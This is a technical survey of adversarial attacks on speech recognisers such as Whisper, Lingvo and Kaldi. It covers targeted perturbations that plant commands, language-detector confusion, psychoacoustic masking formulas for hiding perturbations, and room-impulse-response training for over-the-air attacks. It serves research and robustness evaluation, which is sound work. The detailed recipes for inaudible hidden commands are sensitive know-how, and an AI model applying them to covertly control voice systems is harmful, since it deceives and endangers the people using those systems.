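Olivier and Raj tested nine Whisper models, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and, for comparison, a smaller transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit. They used clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks: 75 for the untargeted attack and 17 for the much slower targeted one. The target was always the same sentence, a command to open a web page. Models with names ending in ".en" are English-only.

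| Model | Clean WER | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB | Targeted success | Average SNR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 37.0 dB |
| tiny.en | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 94.1% | 41.3 dB |
| base.en | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 92.8% | 100% | 38.7 dB |
| small.en | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 67.2% | 82.4% | 40.0 dB |
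| medium.en | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 76.5% | 40.5 dB |
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

At 40 dB, PGD raised the WER of tiny.en from 3.4% to 87.8%. For most of the Whisper models, including the large one, the damage was close to that of white noise with a hundred times the amplitude. However, a model that is more vulnerable to white noise is not necessarily more vulnerable to PGD. White noise raised the SpeechBrain model's WER to 89.1%, compared with 52.0% for Whisper small, which has similar accuracy on clean speech. PGD at 40 dB raised the WER to 63.2% for the SpeechBrain model and 61.5% for Whisper small.

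The PGD columns are best read as lower limits on the WER an attacker could cause. Olivier and Raj also ran an L∞ attack with a radius of 0.0015 and reported an average SNR of 49 dB. It caused a higher WER than the L2 attack at 40 dB for every model in the table (38.8% against 34.1% for the large model). A perturbation at 49 dB is smaller than a 40 dB limit allows, so a perfect L2 attack would have done at least as well. Unless the reported average is wrong or the SNRs vary very widely, the L2 attack fell well short of the worst perturbation within its radius.

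The targeted results come from only 17 recordings, so each success adds about six percentage points, and the differences between neighbouring models mean little. Olivier and Raj say they count an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB. But the successful attacks average 26.6 dB for the large model and 29.5 dB for medium, so some of the counted successes must have been below 30 dB. The percentages probably count success by the transcript alone, which is how the table's heading defines it. Applying the 30 dB threshold would lower the large model's 82.4% success rate, but the averages are not enough to calculate by how much.

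The low SNR also suggests that a typical run of the attack on the large model may have stopped about halfway through the schedule, since four reductions of the radius raise the SNR from 15 dB to about 27 dB. More steps might have produced quieter perturbations. Olivier and Raj raise a similar doubt about encoder-decoder models in general in their comparison of architectures from the same year. Those models looked harder to attack than encoder-only ones, but greater depth can make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the model more robust.

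### Misleading the language detector

If the user does not specify a recording's language, a multilingual Whisper model predicts it from the audio before transcribing. The prediction becomes one of the marker tokens from which the decoder starts. Olivier and Raj's language-confusion attack targets this prediction instead of the words, running PGD for 30 steps to lower the loss for a wrong language. Changing one decision is much easier than changing a whole sentence, and the attack worked at 45 dB.

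An attack that makes Whisper misidentify the spoken language was tested on Whisper medium with 100 sentences in each of seven languages, using English, Tagalog and Serbian as the false languages. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, the WER rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true and false languages. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the attack could raise the WER to 75% or more. Italian and English were less affected, with increases of 16 to 60 percentage points. English speech was unaffected when the false language was set to English, since that is the correct language. A single perturbation reused on many recordings also caused confusion, but less.

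A service that knows which language to expect can avoid this attack by setting the language itself, because Whisper then skips language detection. Using an English-only model also avoids it, because these models have no language detector. Neither measure protects against attacks that target the transcribed words.

### Newer models and newer attacks

White-box results from 2025 and 2026 do not show that newer models resist untargeted attacks any better. The broadest set comes from Nafez and colleagues, who attacked four public models with 50 steps of PGD at 27 dB, using about four hours of speech in each of three languages. Two of the models are recent additions to the families described above. Whisper large-v3-turbo is a faster version of a large Whisper model, and MMS-1B is a CTC model from a project covering more than 1,000 languages. A third model, XLSR, is a multilingual Wav2Vec2 model.

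| Model | Polish WER, clean → attacked | Portuguese WER, clean → attacked | Arabic WER, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.3% → 118.1% | 22.2% → 147.9% | 38.4% → 164.2% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 13.4% → 128.0% | 16.9% → 158.6% | 37.2% → 158.4% |
| XLSR | 18.8% → 102.0% | 30.0% → 117.2% | 35.0% → 124.9% |
| MMS-1B | 12.9% → 104.7% | 19.8% → 171.0% | 34.1% → 136.4% |

Character error rates were between 55% and 89%, so the attack destroyed most of the text rather than just splitting words in the wrong places. These figures are far higher than those from 2022, but the perturbations were also larger, the languages harder for the models, and the attack stronger, so the increase does not show that models have become weaker. Training on adversarial recordings helps only in part. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium and XLSR on such recordings and then attacked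 the resulting models directly, the WER was still between 54% and 62%.

Lower figures in recent papers can also have an ordinary explanation. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, plain PGD achieved 61.1% on Whisper-small, well below the 89.8% that Olivier and Raj reported for the multilingual small model in 2022, even though the newer attack's L∞ radius was four times as large (0.02 instead of 0.005). The recordings differed, but the most likely reason is that 50 small steps made poor use of the larger radius.

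The same doubt applies to the wav2vec 2.0 model that Prescott and colleagues attacked. Its WER was only 17.4% at ε = 0.005, which is roughly 26 dB or quieter, while XLSR, from the same family, exceeded 100% at 27 dB in every language that Nafez and colleagues tried. The models and languages differ, but so do the attacks, and only the one on XLSR used momentum and an adaptive step size. It would be premature to call the wav2vec 2.0 model robust without trying that stronger attack on it.

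Newer evidence on targeted attacks is worse for defenders. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 4,000 steps on 100 English recordings, each with a different target sentence. They attacked four kinds of model, including Whisper, each in three versions that differed in numerical precision, the number format a model uses for its calculations. In ten of the twelve cases, the model output every target exactly. In the other two, the success rate was 99% for an encoder-decoder model and 92% for one version of Whisper.

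Their segmental SNRs for Whisper, 26 to 32 dB, are not directly comparable with the 2022 figures. The targets were also ordinary sentences from the same collection of audiobooks, which may be easier to produce than a command with a web address. Even so, the result suggests that many of the 2022 failures came from the limits of the attack rather than any resistance in Whisper.

A targeted perturbation of this kind breaks easily, because the attack keeps shrinking it until it only just works. Pizarro and colleagues computed perturbations for Whisper at 32-bit precision and then ran the same model at 16 bits. In 72 of 100 cases the output no longer matched the target exactly, although the transcription could still be wrong. For their CTC model, the same change caused 28 of 100 to miss the target. An evaluator who computes perturbations in one format and tests them in another will therefore underestimate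 the threat. An attacker can optimise over all the formats at once. When Pizarro and colleagues did this on German speech, every attack succeeded again.

Carlini and Wagner had also found that slight random noise or MP3 compression was enough to break their quietest perturbations. Perturbations built to survive the noise had to be about 10 dB louder, and those built to survive the compression had to be about 15 dB louder.

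## Keeping the perturbation below the threshold of hearing

An attacker can make a perturbation harder to hear without making it smaller, by moving its energy to the moments and frequencies where the recording is loud. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 encoders rely on this effect, called masking, to discard detail that listeners would not hear.

SNR does not account for masking. Suppose a recording contains a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz. According to the hearing model described below, an added 35 dB tone at 1,100 Hz would be inaudible, but a 20 dB tone at 3,300 Hz would be well above the threshold, because hearing is very sensitive at that frequency and nothing masks the tone. The inaudible tone is the larger perturbation, with an SNR of 25 dB compared with 40 dB for the audible one.

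Listening tests also show that added sounds of equal energy can differ in how much they annoy listeners. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people rated speech with adversarial perturbations higher than speech with white noise of the same energy, particularly when both were strong. Listeners in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of speaker recognition, preferred perturbations made from environmental sounds to noise-like ones.

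In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025), 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The rank correlation between SNR and their ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation is probably higher for additive perturbations alone, because some of the clips had a changed pitch or speed, which sharply lowers the SNR however the result sounds.

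### Computing the masking threshold

The masking threshold is the level, at each time and frequency, below which the recording makes an added sound inaudible. Qin and colleagues compute it once, from the clean recording, in four steps.

1. **Take the short-time spectrum.** They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, one every 512 samples, and compute the power at each frequency in decibels. At 16,000 samples per second, a window lasts 128 milliseconds and the frequencies are about 8 Hz apart. They then shift the scale so that the loudest point is at 96 dB. This stands in for the real playback level, which an audio file does not contain.

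2. **Choose the maskers.** A masker is a peak in the spectrum that is above the threshold in quiet (the faintest level a listener can hear in silence) and is the strongest point within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that match how the ear separates frequencies. Qin and colleagues add the power of the two neighbouring points to each masker. They treat every masker as a pure tone, because tones mask less than noise does and the resulting threshold is therefore stricter.

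3. **Spread each masker's effect to nearby frequencies.** For a masker with level M at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at its own frequency is M − 6.025 − 0.275b. Towards lower frequencies, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher frequencies, it falls by 27 − 0.37 · max(M − 40, 0) dB per Bark, so it falls more slowly when the masker is loud.

4. **Combine the thresholds.** The global threshold θ at frequency k is the sum, in units of power, of the threshold in quiet Q and the thresholds T of all the maskers:

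θ(k) = 10 · log₁₀(10^(Q(k)/10) + Σ over maskers j of 10^(Tⱼ(k)/10))

The threshold in quiet comes from a standard formula, with f in kilohertz:

Q(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · exp(−0.6 · (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

This gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. For a single tone at 1,000 Hz, step 3 gives the following thresholds:

| Frequency of the added sound | Threshold, 60 dB masker | Threshold, 80 dB masker |
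|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz (one Bark below) | 25 dB | 45 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 52 dB | 72 dB |
| 1,165 Hz (one Bark above) | 32 dB | 59 dB |
| 1,355 Hz (two Bark above) | 12 dB | 47 dB |

Making the masker 20 dB louder raises the threshold two Bark above it by 35 dB. A perturbation can therefore be large and still inaudible during loud speech, especially just above the strongest frequencies, but it has to be very small during a pause.

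The model only approximates hearing. A pause shorter than 128 milliseconds never fills a whole window, so the speech on either side raises the calculated threshold during the pause too. A perturbation just under the threshold in quiet may also become audible if a listener plays the audio louder than the level assumed in the model.

### Penalising only the audible part

Qin and colleagues build the threshold into the attack through a hinge penalty, which is zero up to a limit and rises beyond it. If p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, on the same decibel scale as the recording, the penalty for one window is

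H = average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

A component 10 dB below the threshold adds nothing to the hinge penalty, and one 3 dB above it adds 3 to the sum before averaging. An L2 penalty would keep reducing the first component, although nobody could hear the difference. The hinge lets the attacker use all the energy that the recording masks.

The logarithm can make the gradients unstable, so Qin and colleagues remove it and compare powers instead of decibels. This changes which components are penalised most. A component at 53 dB where the threshold is 50 dB exceeds it by about 100,000 units of power. A component at 20 dB where the threshold is −5 dB exceeds it by only about 100, although it is 25 dB above the threshold instead of 3 dB and is probably easier to hear. The simplified penalty therefore barely penalises faint sounds in quiet parts of the audio, which may be one reason some listeners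 could still hear the perturbation.

The attack minimises the cross-entropy loss of the target sentence plus the penalty multiplied by a weight w. Minimising this sum from the start works badly, because it is hard to fool the model and hide a large perturbation at the same time. Qin and colleagues therefore divide the attack into two stages.

The first stage runs for 1,000 steps without using the threshold of hearing. Much like Carlini and Wagner's attack, it searches within a shrinking L∞ radius for a perturbation that makes the recognizer output the target sentence.

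The second stage starts from that perturbation, removes the radius and runs for 4,000 steps with the penalty switched on. The penalty's weight w starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the attack multiplies w by 1.2 if the model outputs the target sentence, and every 50 steps it multiplies w by 0.8 if the model does not. The audible parts of the perturbation get quieter until the model stops outputting the target, and then the attack relaxes the penalty to recover it. Without a radius, individual samples of the perturbation can end up larger than after the first stage.

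### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings to attack Lingvo, an encoder-decoder model. Each target was another LibriSpeech sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo output all 1,000 targets exactly, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without an error.

To find out whether people could hear the perturbations, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. Each listener answered 20 questions in one of three experiments. The researchers removed three people who failed questions with obvious answers. They used a random 100 of the 1,000 recordings and compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's, using the same targets.

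| Question | Clean recording | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two versions sounds more natural? (chose the clean original over this one) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes, compared with the clean original) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

When listeners compared the two attacks directly, they judged the masked version more natural 83% of the time, which suggests that masking made the perturbation harder to hear.

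Whether it made the attack inaudible depends on the question asked. The first experiment is closest to a real attack, in which the victim hears one recording without the original for comparison. The difference between 19% and 23% in that experiment was not statistically significant. However, if the listeners and questions were divided evenly, each percentage is based on only about 170 answers, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

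In the second experiment, listeners chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had heard no difference. They would reach 66% by hearing the perturbation in about a third of the pairs and guessing in the rest. They could replay the audio as often as they liked, and they became slightly better at the task with practice. The perturbations are therefore hard to notice in isolation, but some people can hear some of them in a direct comparison.

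Online listening tests are also weak evidence that a perturbation is imperceptible, because researchers have little control over participants' hearing or equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) makes this point about Mechanical Turk and recommends testing claims of imperceptibility in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones.

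### Parallel work on Kaldi

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls et al., 2018) had already applied masking to attacks on Kaldi, a toolkit that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for finding the most likely sequence of words. The attack takes its thresholds from MP3 compression and uses them to scale the gradient instead of adding a penalty. It takes nearly a full step where the perturbation is far below the threshold, and the step shrinks to zero as the perturbation reaches its limit. A margin λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

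They also chose the timing of the hidden command to fit the recording, which made the attack more successful and quieter. The table gives their results for speech after 500 steps. The WER compares the output with the attacker's target, so a low value means the attack worked. The third column is their measure of how far the perturbation exceeds the threshold.

| Margin λ | WER against the target | Audible excess | SNR of successful attacks |
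|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

A strict threshold made the attack much harder. Schönherr and colleagues also paired recordings and targets at random, excluding only pairs with too much target speech per second. With up to 5,000 steps, the attack usually succeeded on these pairs, even at a margin of zero. In the last two rows, the strictest setting had the least audible excess but not the best SNR, which shows why SNR is a poor guide to audibility.

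Schönherr and colleagues tested their perturbations on listeners wearing headphones in a soundproof chamber. In one test, 22 people transcribed what they heard. Their WER was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the attacked ones, and nobody recognised the hidden command. The speech therefore remained just as intelligible, but this doesn't establish that the perturbations were inaudible, because a listener can understand every word and still hear noise.

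The other test measured sound quality using MUSHRA, in which listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor "anchor", which help to identify unreliable listeners. After excluding three of 30 participants, Schönherr and colleagues found that the masked versions scored significantly higher than the unmasked attack, which served as the anchor. The originals nearly always scored about 100. The masked versions normally scored lower, and came close to the original in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birdsong. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a defence, instead creates the anchor by adding the combined noise of the attacks to the original, at a segmental SNR at least 6 dB worse than that of any attack under test.

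### What automatic scores can replace

Listening tests are slow, so many papers report an automatic quality score instead. The most common is PESQ, which the International Telecommunication Union standardised for telephone systems in 2001 and replaced with POLQA in 2011. PESQ aligns the altered recording with the original in time and level, converts both to a representation based on hearing, adds up the differences and turns the total into a predicted listener rating (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026, *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*).

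PESQ can reflect improvements that SNR does not. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made DeepSpeech output "open the door" for 100 recordings, with and without a masking term in the loss. Both versions succeeded every time. Masking made the perturbation about 55% larger in amplitude, lowering the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but it raised PESQ from 3.3 to 4.0. Their term weights the perturbation's energy at each frequency instead of applying a hinge. Where the threshold is 50 dB higher, the same energy adds a thousandth as much to the loss. With a stronger masking term, PESQ came close to its maximum of 4.5. They concluded that a listener would hear no difference, and wrote that PESQ "eliminates the need for human listening tests".

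PESQ agrees well with listeners when the damage is obvious. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, asked 14 people to rate 80 recordings, most of them altered by attacks on a speech-quality model. The correlation between PESQ and the ratings was 0.90 for individual recordings and 0.96 for the averages of each attack. But even the best-sounding attack averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the originals, so the test provides little evidence about how well PESQ predicts whether listeners will notice a perturbation near the threshold of hearing. Huang and Toda used PESQ to choose examples and then checked them with listeners.

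PESQ becomes less trustworthy when someone optimises for it. De Oliveira and colleagues compared speech-denoising models trained with and without a PESQ term. For one model, adding the term raised the PESQ score from 2.9 to 3.7 on a standard test set. In a blind test, however, 12 audio experts generally preferred the versions trained without it. An attacker who optimises against a hearing model and then measures the result with a similar one also risks a misleadingly good score, because both models may miss the same audible faults.

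Scores from different datasets are not comparable either. *Audio Similarity is Unreliable as a Proxy for Audio Quality* (2022) gives cases in which PESQ ranks recordings from two datasets in the opposite order from listeners. Adding the same noise to the original and the altered recording could raise the score by up to 0.2. The PESQ of 3.0 that Nafez and colleagues report for Polish speech therefore does not show that their perturbations sound worse than those of Szurley and Kolter.

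Even within one dataset, PESQ and SNR can give different rankings of which attack is quieter. Parveez's student poster, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, compares three attacks on 113 recordings. Against Wav2Vec2, Carlini and Wagner's attack had an SNR of 18.9 dB and a PESQ of 1.6, while an attack that imitates reverberation had a worse SNR, 15.5 dB, but a better PESQ, 1.9. Only a test with listeners could show which ranking is right.

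Neural networks trained on human ratings are another option, but they can also be attacked. Huang and Toda severely damaged speech while keeping its score high on UTMOS, a popular network of this kind. They avoided NISQA, the score reported in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, as their reference because it might have the same weakness. An evaluator can reasonably use automatic scores to discard plainly audible perturbations and to compare settings of one attack, but calling a perturbation imperceptible requires a blind test with people.

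### Listening evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most careful recent test attacked models that remove background noise, not speech recognition models. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, used perturbations that made these models output gibberish. They noted that listeners could still hear earlier masked attacks, so they lowered the whole threshold by 12 dB in most experiments, which cut the allowed amplitude to a quarter, and by 16 dB in the listening study.

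They also modelled masking over time. A loud sound hides quieter sounds for up to 100 milliseconds after it ends and for up to 20 milliseconds before it begins. In a test on one recording, they had to relax the threshold by 3.6 dB to do the same damage without modelling this effect. With the original threshold of Qin and colleagues, the attack was stronger but had the most audible artefacts of the five methods compared.

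In the listening study, 15 audio and multimedia researchers each heard 12 pairs of clips and tried to identify the attacked one. They were right 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The difference was not significant under a conservative test that allowed for variation between listeners and between clips, although Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that it might be significant under other tests. The clips also contained reverberation and some background noise, which help to hide a perturbation. This suggests that a stricter threshold can make a perturbation close to inaudible even to experts, but it does not show that an attack on a speech recogniser would still succeed under that threshold.

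Other recent attacks are easier to hear. Nafez and colleagues use no masking, and the energy of their perturbations varies by only about 5% from one moment to the next, which is consistent with the hiss between words. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks the components that turn speech into discrete units for language models. It uses masking, but listeners rated its audio quality at only 3.01. The paper compares the noise to that of a typical café or street and aims to keep the recording usable, not to make the perturbation imperceptible.

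A perturbation is even harder to hide if it has to work when played aloud in a room. Qin and colleagues found that listeners noticed perturbations designed for this far more often than those that were not, even with masking, and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* describes attacks played through loudspeakers as typically audible.

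## Using room impulse responses in an attack

A perturbation that works as a digital file usually fails when played in a room, because the room changes the sound. Attackers therefore simulate rooms while computing the perturbation. They represent each room by its room impulse response (RIR), the recording that a microphone would make of an ideal click in that room.

### A click in a room

The microphone first picks up the direct sound, which travels in a straight line. Early reflections follow within milliseconds. These are separate, weaker copies of the click that have bounced off the floor, the ceiling or a wall. Later, reflections of reflections arrive so close together that they merge into a tail, which dies away roughly exponentially. The reverberation time, T60, is the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*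 (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) simulates rooms with reverberation times from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

A room treats every sample of speech like a small click. It repeats each one with the same pattern of delays and strengths, and the microphone records the sum. If r is the RIR, the sound at the microphone is

(x * r)[n] = r[0]·x[n] + r[1]·x[n−1] + r[2]·x[n−2] + …

This operation is called convolution. At 16,000 samples per second, an RIR lasting half a second has 8,000 values. Each RIR describes one source position and one microphone position, so moving either changes it.

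### Simulated and measured responses

Most simulators use the image source method, which replaces each reflection with a mirror image of the source. Suppose a speaker's mouth and a microphone are 2 metres apart, both 1.57 metres above a hard floor. The sound reflected by the floor travels 3.72 metres, the same distance as a straight line to the microphone from a second mouth 1.57 metres below the floor, so it arrives 5 milliseconds after the direct sound. Amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so the reflection has 54% of the direct sound's amplitude, or about half after the floor has absorbed a little. The simulator does the same for the other surfaces, then for images of images, and adds up the results.

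*Imperio* (2019), which attacks the Kaldi toolkit, describes a room to a room impulse response simulator with ten numbers: three for the dimensions of a box-shaped room, three for the position of the source, three for the position of the microphone, and one for the reverberation time. Drawing these numbers at random gives a new room with almost no computation.

Researchers can also measure responses by playing a test signal in a real room. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a study of how to keep speech recognition services from transcribing private speech, uses 615 measured responses from two public collections, the Aachen impulse response database and the MIT IR Survey. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) also uses 615, from several databases including Aachen's.

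The test signal used to measure a room impulse response passes through a loudspeaker and a microphone, so, as *AS2T* (2022) points out, the result combines the response of the room with that of the equipment. This helps an attacker whose audio will also pass through a loudspeaker, although the equipment in the attack may alter the sound differently. An image-source simulation leaves out the equipment, furniture and irregular walls. Neither kind of response captures distortion that convolution cannot express. Schwarzer and colleagues list nonlinear distortion, automatic gain control and audio compression among the effects missing from their simulations.

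### Why reverberation is not a small perturbation

The floor reflection is enough to show why the usual measures of size fail for reverberation. Keep only the direct sound, at full amplitude, and one reflection at half amplitude 5 milliseconds (80 samples) later:

heard[n] = x[n] + 0.5 · x[n−80]

At 200 Hz, a wave repeats every 5 milliseconds, so the reflection is in step with the direct sound and adds to it. At 100 Hz it is half a cycle behind and subtracts. For a frequency f in hertz, the room multiplies the amplitude by

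|R(f)| = √(1.25 + cos(2π · 0.005 · f))

This factor is 1.5 at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, a boost of 3.5 dB, and 0.5 at 100, 300 and 500 Hz, a cut of 6.0 dB. The pattern continues at higher frequencies, and the strongest and weakest frequencies differ by about 9.5 dB.

A listener would still understand every word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ClearMask*, a study of protecting voices from cloning, that a reflection arriving within 30 milliseconds blends with the original sound, while a later one is heard as an echo. But if we count the reflection as added noise, it is a perturbation of 0.5 · x[n−80]. Its L2 norm is half that of the speech, so the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(2), or 6 dB. In the earlier example of a ten-second recording, the perturbation's norm is 10, fifty times the radius at 40 dB. If the speech peaks at 0.5, the reflection can change a sample by up to 0.25, fifty times an L∞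 radius of 0.005.

Even a delay with no reflection counts as heavy noise by this measure. If x[n] and x[n−80] are about as different as two unrelated sounds of equal strength, their difference has about twice the power of x[n], which gives an SNR of about −3 dB. A listener would hear the same recording starting 5 milliseconds late.

Reverberation filters speech, changing the strength and timing of frequencies already in it. It adds nothing to a silence unless there was sound shortly before. Any ordinary room therefore changes the waveform by far more than a small additive radius allows, so a model's robustness within that radius doesn't show how well it handles reverberation.

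### Three meanings of "RIR noise"

Papers and software sometimes describe room impulse responses (RIRs) as a kind of noise. This description can refer to three different experiments, whose results are not interchangeable. The attacker may convolve the audio with RIRs while computing an additive perturbation, so that the perturbation still works when the audio is played in a room. An evaluator may convolve ordinary speech with RIRs to test how a model handles reverberation, with no attacker involved. Or the attacker may alter the RIR itself, so that the reverberation makes the model produce a wrong transcript.

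Reverberation causes transcription errors even without an attack, so an attack in a room needs to be compared with the error rate on clean recordings in that room. Qin and colleagues found that Lingvo's word error rate was 4.47% on 1,000 clean recordings without reverberation and 15.42% on 100 clean recordings in simulated rooms. The share of sentences it transcribed perfectly fell from 58.6% to 31.4%. The samples differ, so these changes only approximate the effect of reverberation. If an untargeted attack produced a word error rate of 20% in those rooms, reverberation would account for most of it.

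### Optimising over rooms that the attacker has not seen

If the attacker knows the RIR, the attack changes very little. The model receives r * (x + δ) instead of x + δ, so for a target sentence t the attacker minimises

L(r * (x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Convolution is linear, which means that r * (x + δ) = r * x + r * δ. The room filters the speech and the perturbation alike, and the attacker can calculate gradients through it. If g is the gradient with respect to the sound at the microphone, the gradient with respect to sample k of the perturbation is

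r[0]·g[k] + r[1]·g[k+1] + r[2]·g[k+2] + …

In the room with one reflection, this gradient is g[k] + 0.5 · g[k+80], because sample k reaches the microphone twice and affects the loss both times. An attack computed without the room uses only g[k]. Where the two terms have opposite signs, the reflection counteracts the direct sound's effect on the loss.

An attacker who does not know the room can instead choose a distribution of plausible rooms, 𝓡, and minimise the average loss over all of them:

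J(δ) = E over r drawn from 𝓡 of L(r * (x + δ), t)

Nobody can calculate this average exactly, but sampling gives an estimate. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an attacker who draws K rooms can use

∇J(δ) ≈ (1/K) · Σ over the K rooms of ∇L(r * (x + δ), t)

The estimate is correct on average even when K is 1. This approach is called expectation over transformation, and researchers first developed it for images that have to fool a model after being printed and photographed.

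### The simulated rooms of Qin and colleagues

Qin and colleagues drew 1,000 random room configurations for training and another 100 from the same distribution for testing. They attacked 100 recordings in two stages, with a full sentence as the target for each recording.

The first stage lasts 2,000 steps and searches for a small perturbation. Each step samples one room and updates the perturbation using the gradient for that room. The L∞ radius starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. The attack lowers it whenever the perturbation works in a single random room, so the resulting perturbation may fail in another room.

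The second stage therefore allows a larger perturbation by adding 300 or 400 to the radius reached so far. It keeps the new radius fixed for 4,000 smaller steps. It also applies a stricter test, counting a perturbation as successful only if Lingvo outputs the target in all ten newly drawn rooms. The increase is modest compared with the starting radius, but even 300 is about 0.009 on a scale from −1 to 1, nearly twice the L∞ radius of 0.005 in the earlier examples.

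They then ran another 10,000 steps with the penalty for exceeding the masking threshold added, to make the perturbation harder to hear. They calculated the threshold from the recording without reverberation, so they didn't have to recalculate it for every room. This is reasonable because, at each frequency, the room boosts or cuts the perturbation by the same amount as the speech that masks it. The approximation is less accurate when much of the reverberation lasts longer than the hearing model's 128-millisecond window.

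| Audio in the simulated test rooms | Sentences transcribed exactly as intended | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Attacks computed without rooms | 0% | – |
| Trained on rooms, radius raised by 300 | 63.0% | 14.5% |
| Trained on rooms, radius raised by 400 | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Trained on rooms, with masking | 49.7% | 23.0% |

The intended sentence is what the speaker said for clean speech and the attacker's target for the attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked attack without room training succeeded every time on the digital files but never produced their targets in these rooms. When the attack included room training, Lingvo output the exact target sentence about twice as often as it transcribed clean speech without error in the same rooms.

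The 49.7% success rate for masking probably overstates how well the attack works. Qin and colleagues could make 81% of the room-trained perturbations much quieter while keeping them robust. The other 19% never worked in eight of ten random training rooms during the final stage. If the success rate covers only the 81%, as their description suggests, counting the rest as failures would lower it to about 40%.

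The test rooms were new to the attack, but they came from the same simulator and distribution as the training rooms. The experiment therefore shows that a perturbation can work in a new room that resembles the training rooms. Qin and colleagues say that their perturbations did not fully work when played through the air.

Making the perturbations robust also made them much easier to hear. In a repeat of the listening experiments, people heard noise in 6% of the clean recordings, 83% of the room-trained recordings with masking and 100% of those without it. When asked to pick the original from a pair, they were right 89% of the time with masking and 97% without. For the masked attack without room training, listeners had been right 66% of the time.

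Listeners reported noise in fewer clean recordings in this test than in the one without room training. Qin and colleagues suggest that people who have just heard obvious noise are less likely to imagine it where there is none. This makes comparisons between the two tests less exact, but it does not explain the rise from 23% to 83% for the masked perturbations.

Ettenhofer and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different model, 50 recordings and four target sentences. Training on room impulse responses lowered the average SNR from 22.7 to 15.6 dB, which means the perturbation's amplitude more than doubled. The attack succeeded on 72% of the recordings instead of 95%. Their 25 listeners judged 82% of the original recordings clean, but only 2% of those with room-trained perturbations, or 6% when the attack also used masking.

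### How many rooms to use

Using one room at each step takes only one pass through the model, but the gradient is noisy because the next room may require a different change. Averaging over eight independent rooms reduces this noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but takes eight passes. With the same amount of computation, the attacker could take eight times as many steps with one room each. Qin and colleagues used one room for the gradient and ten to decide whether the perturbation worked, which is a sensible compromise. None of the studies here compares one room with several using the same amount of computation.

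The size of the pool matters too, because an attacker with a fixed set of RIRs minimises the average loss over that set, and the perturbation can overfit to those responses. Ettenhofer and colleagues avoid this by generating new responses at every step with FAST-RIR, a neural network fast enough to run inside the optimisation. At each step they convolve eight copies of the audio with different responses, so a run of 5,000 steps uses 40,000 responses.

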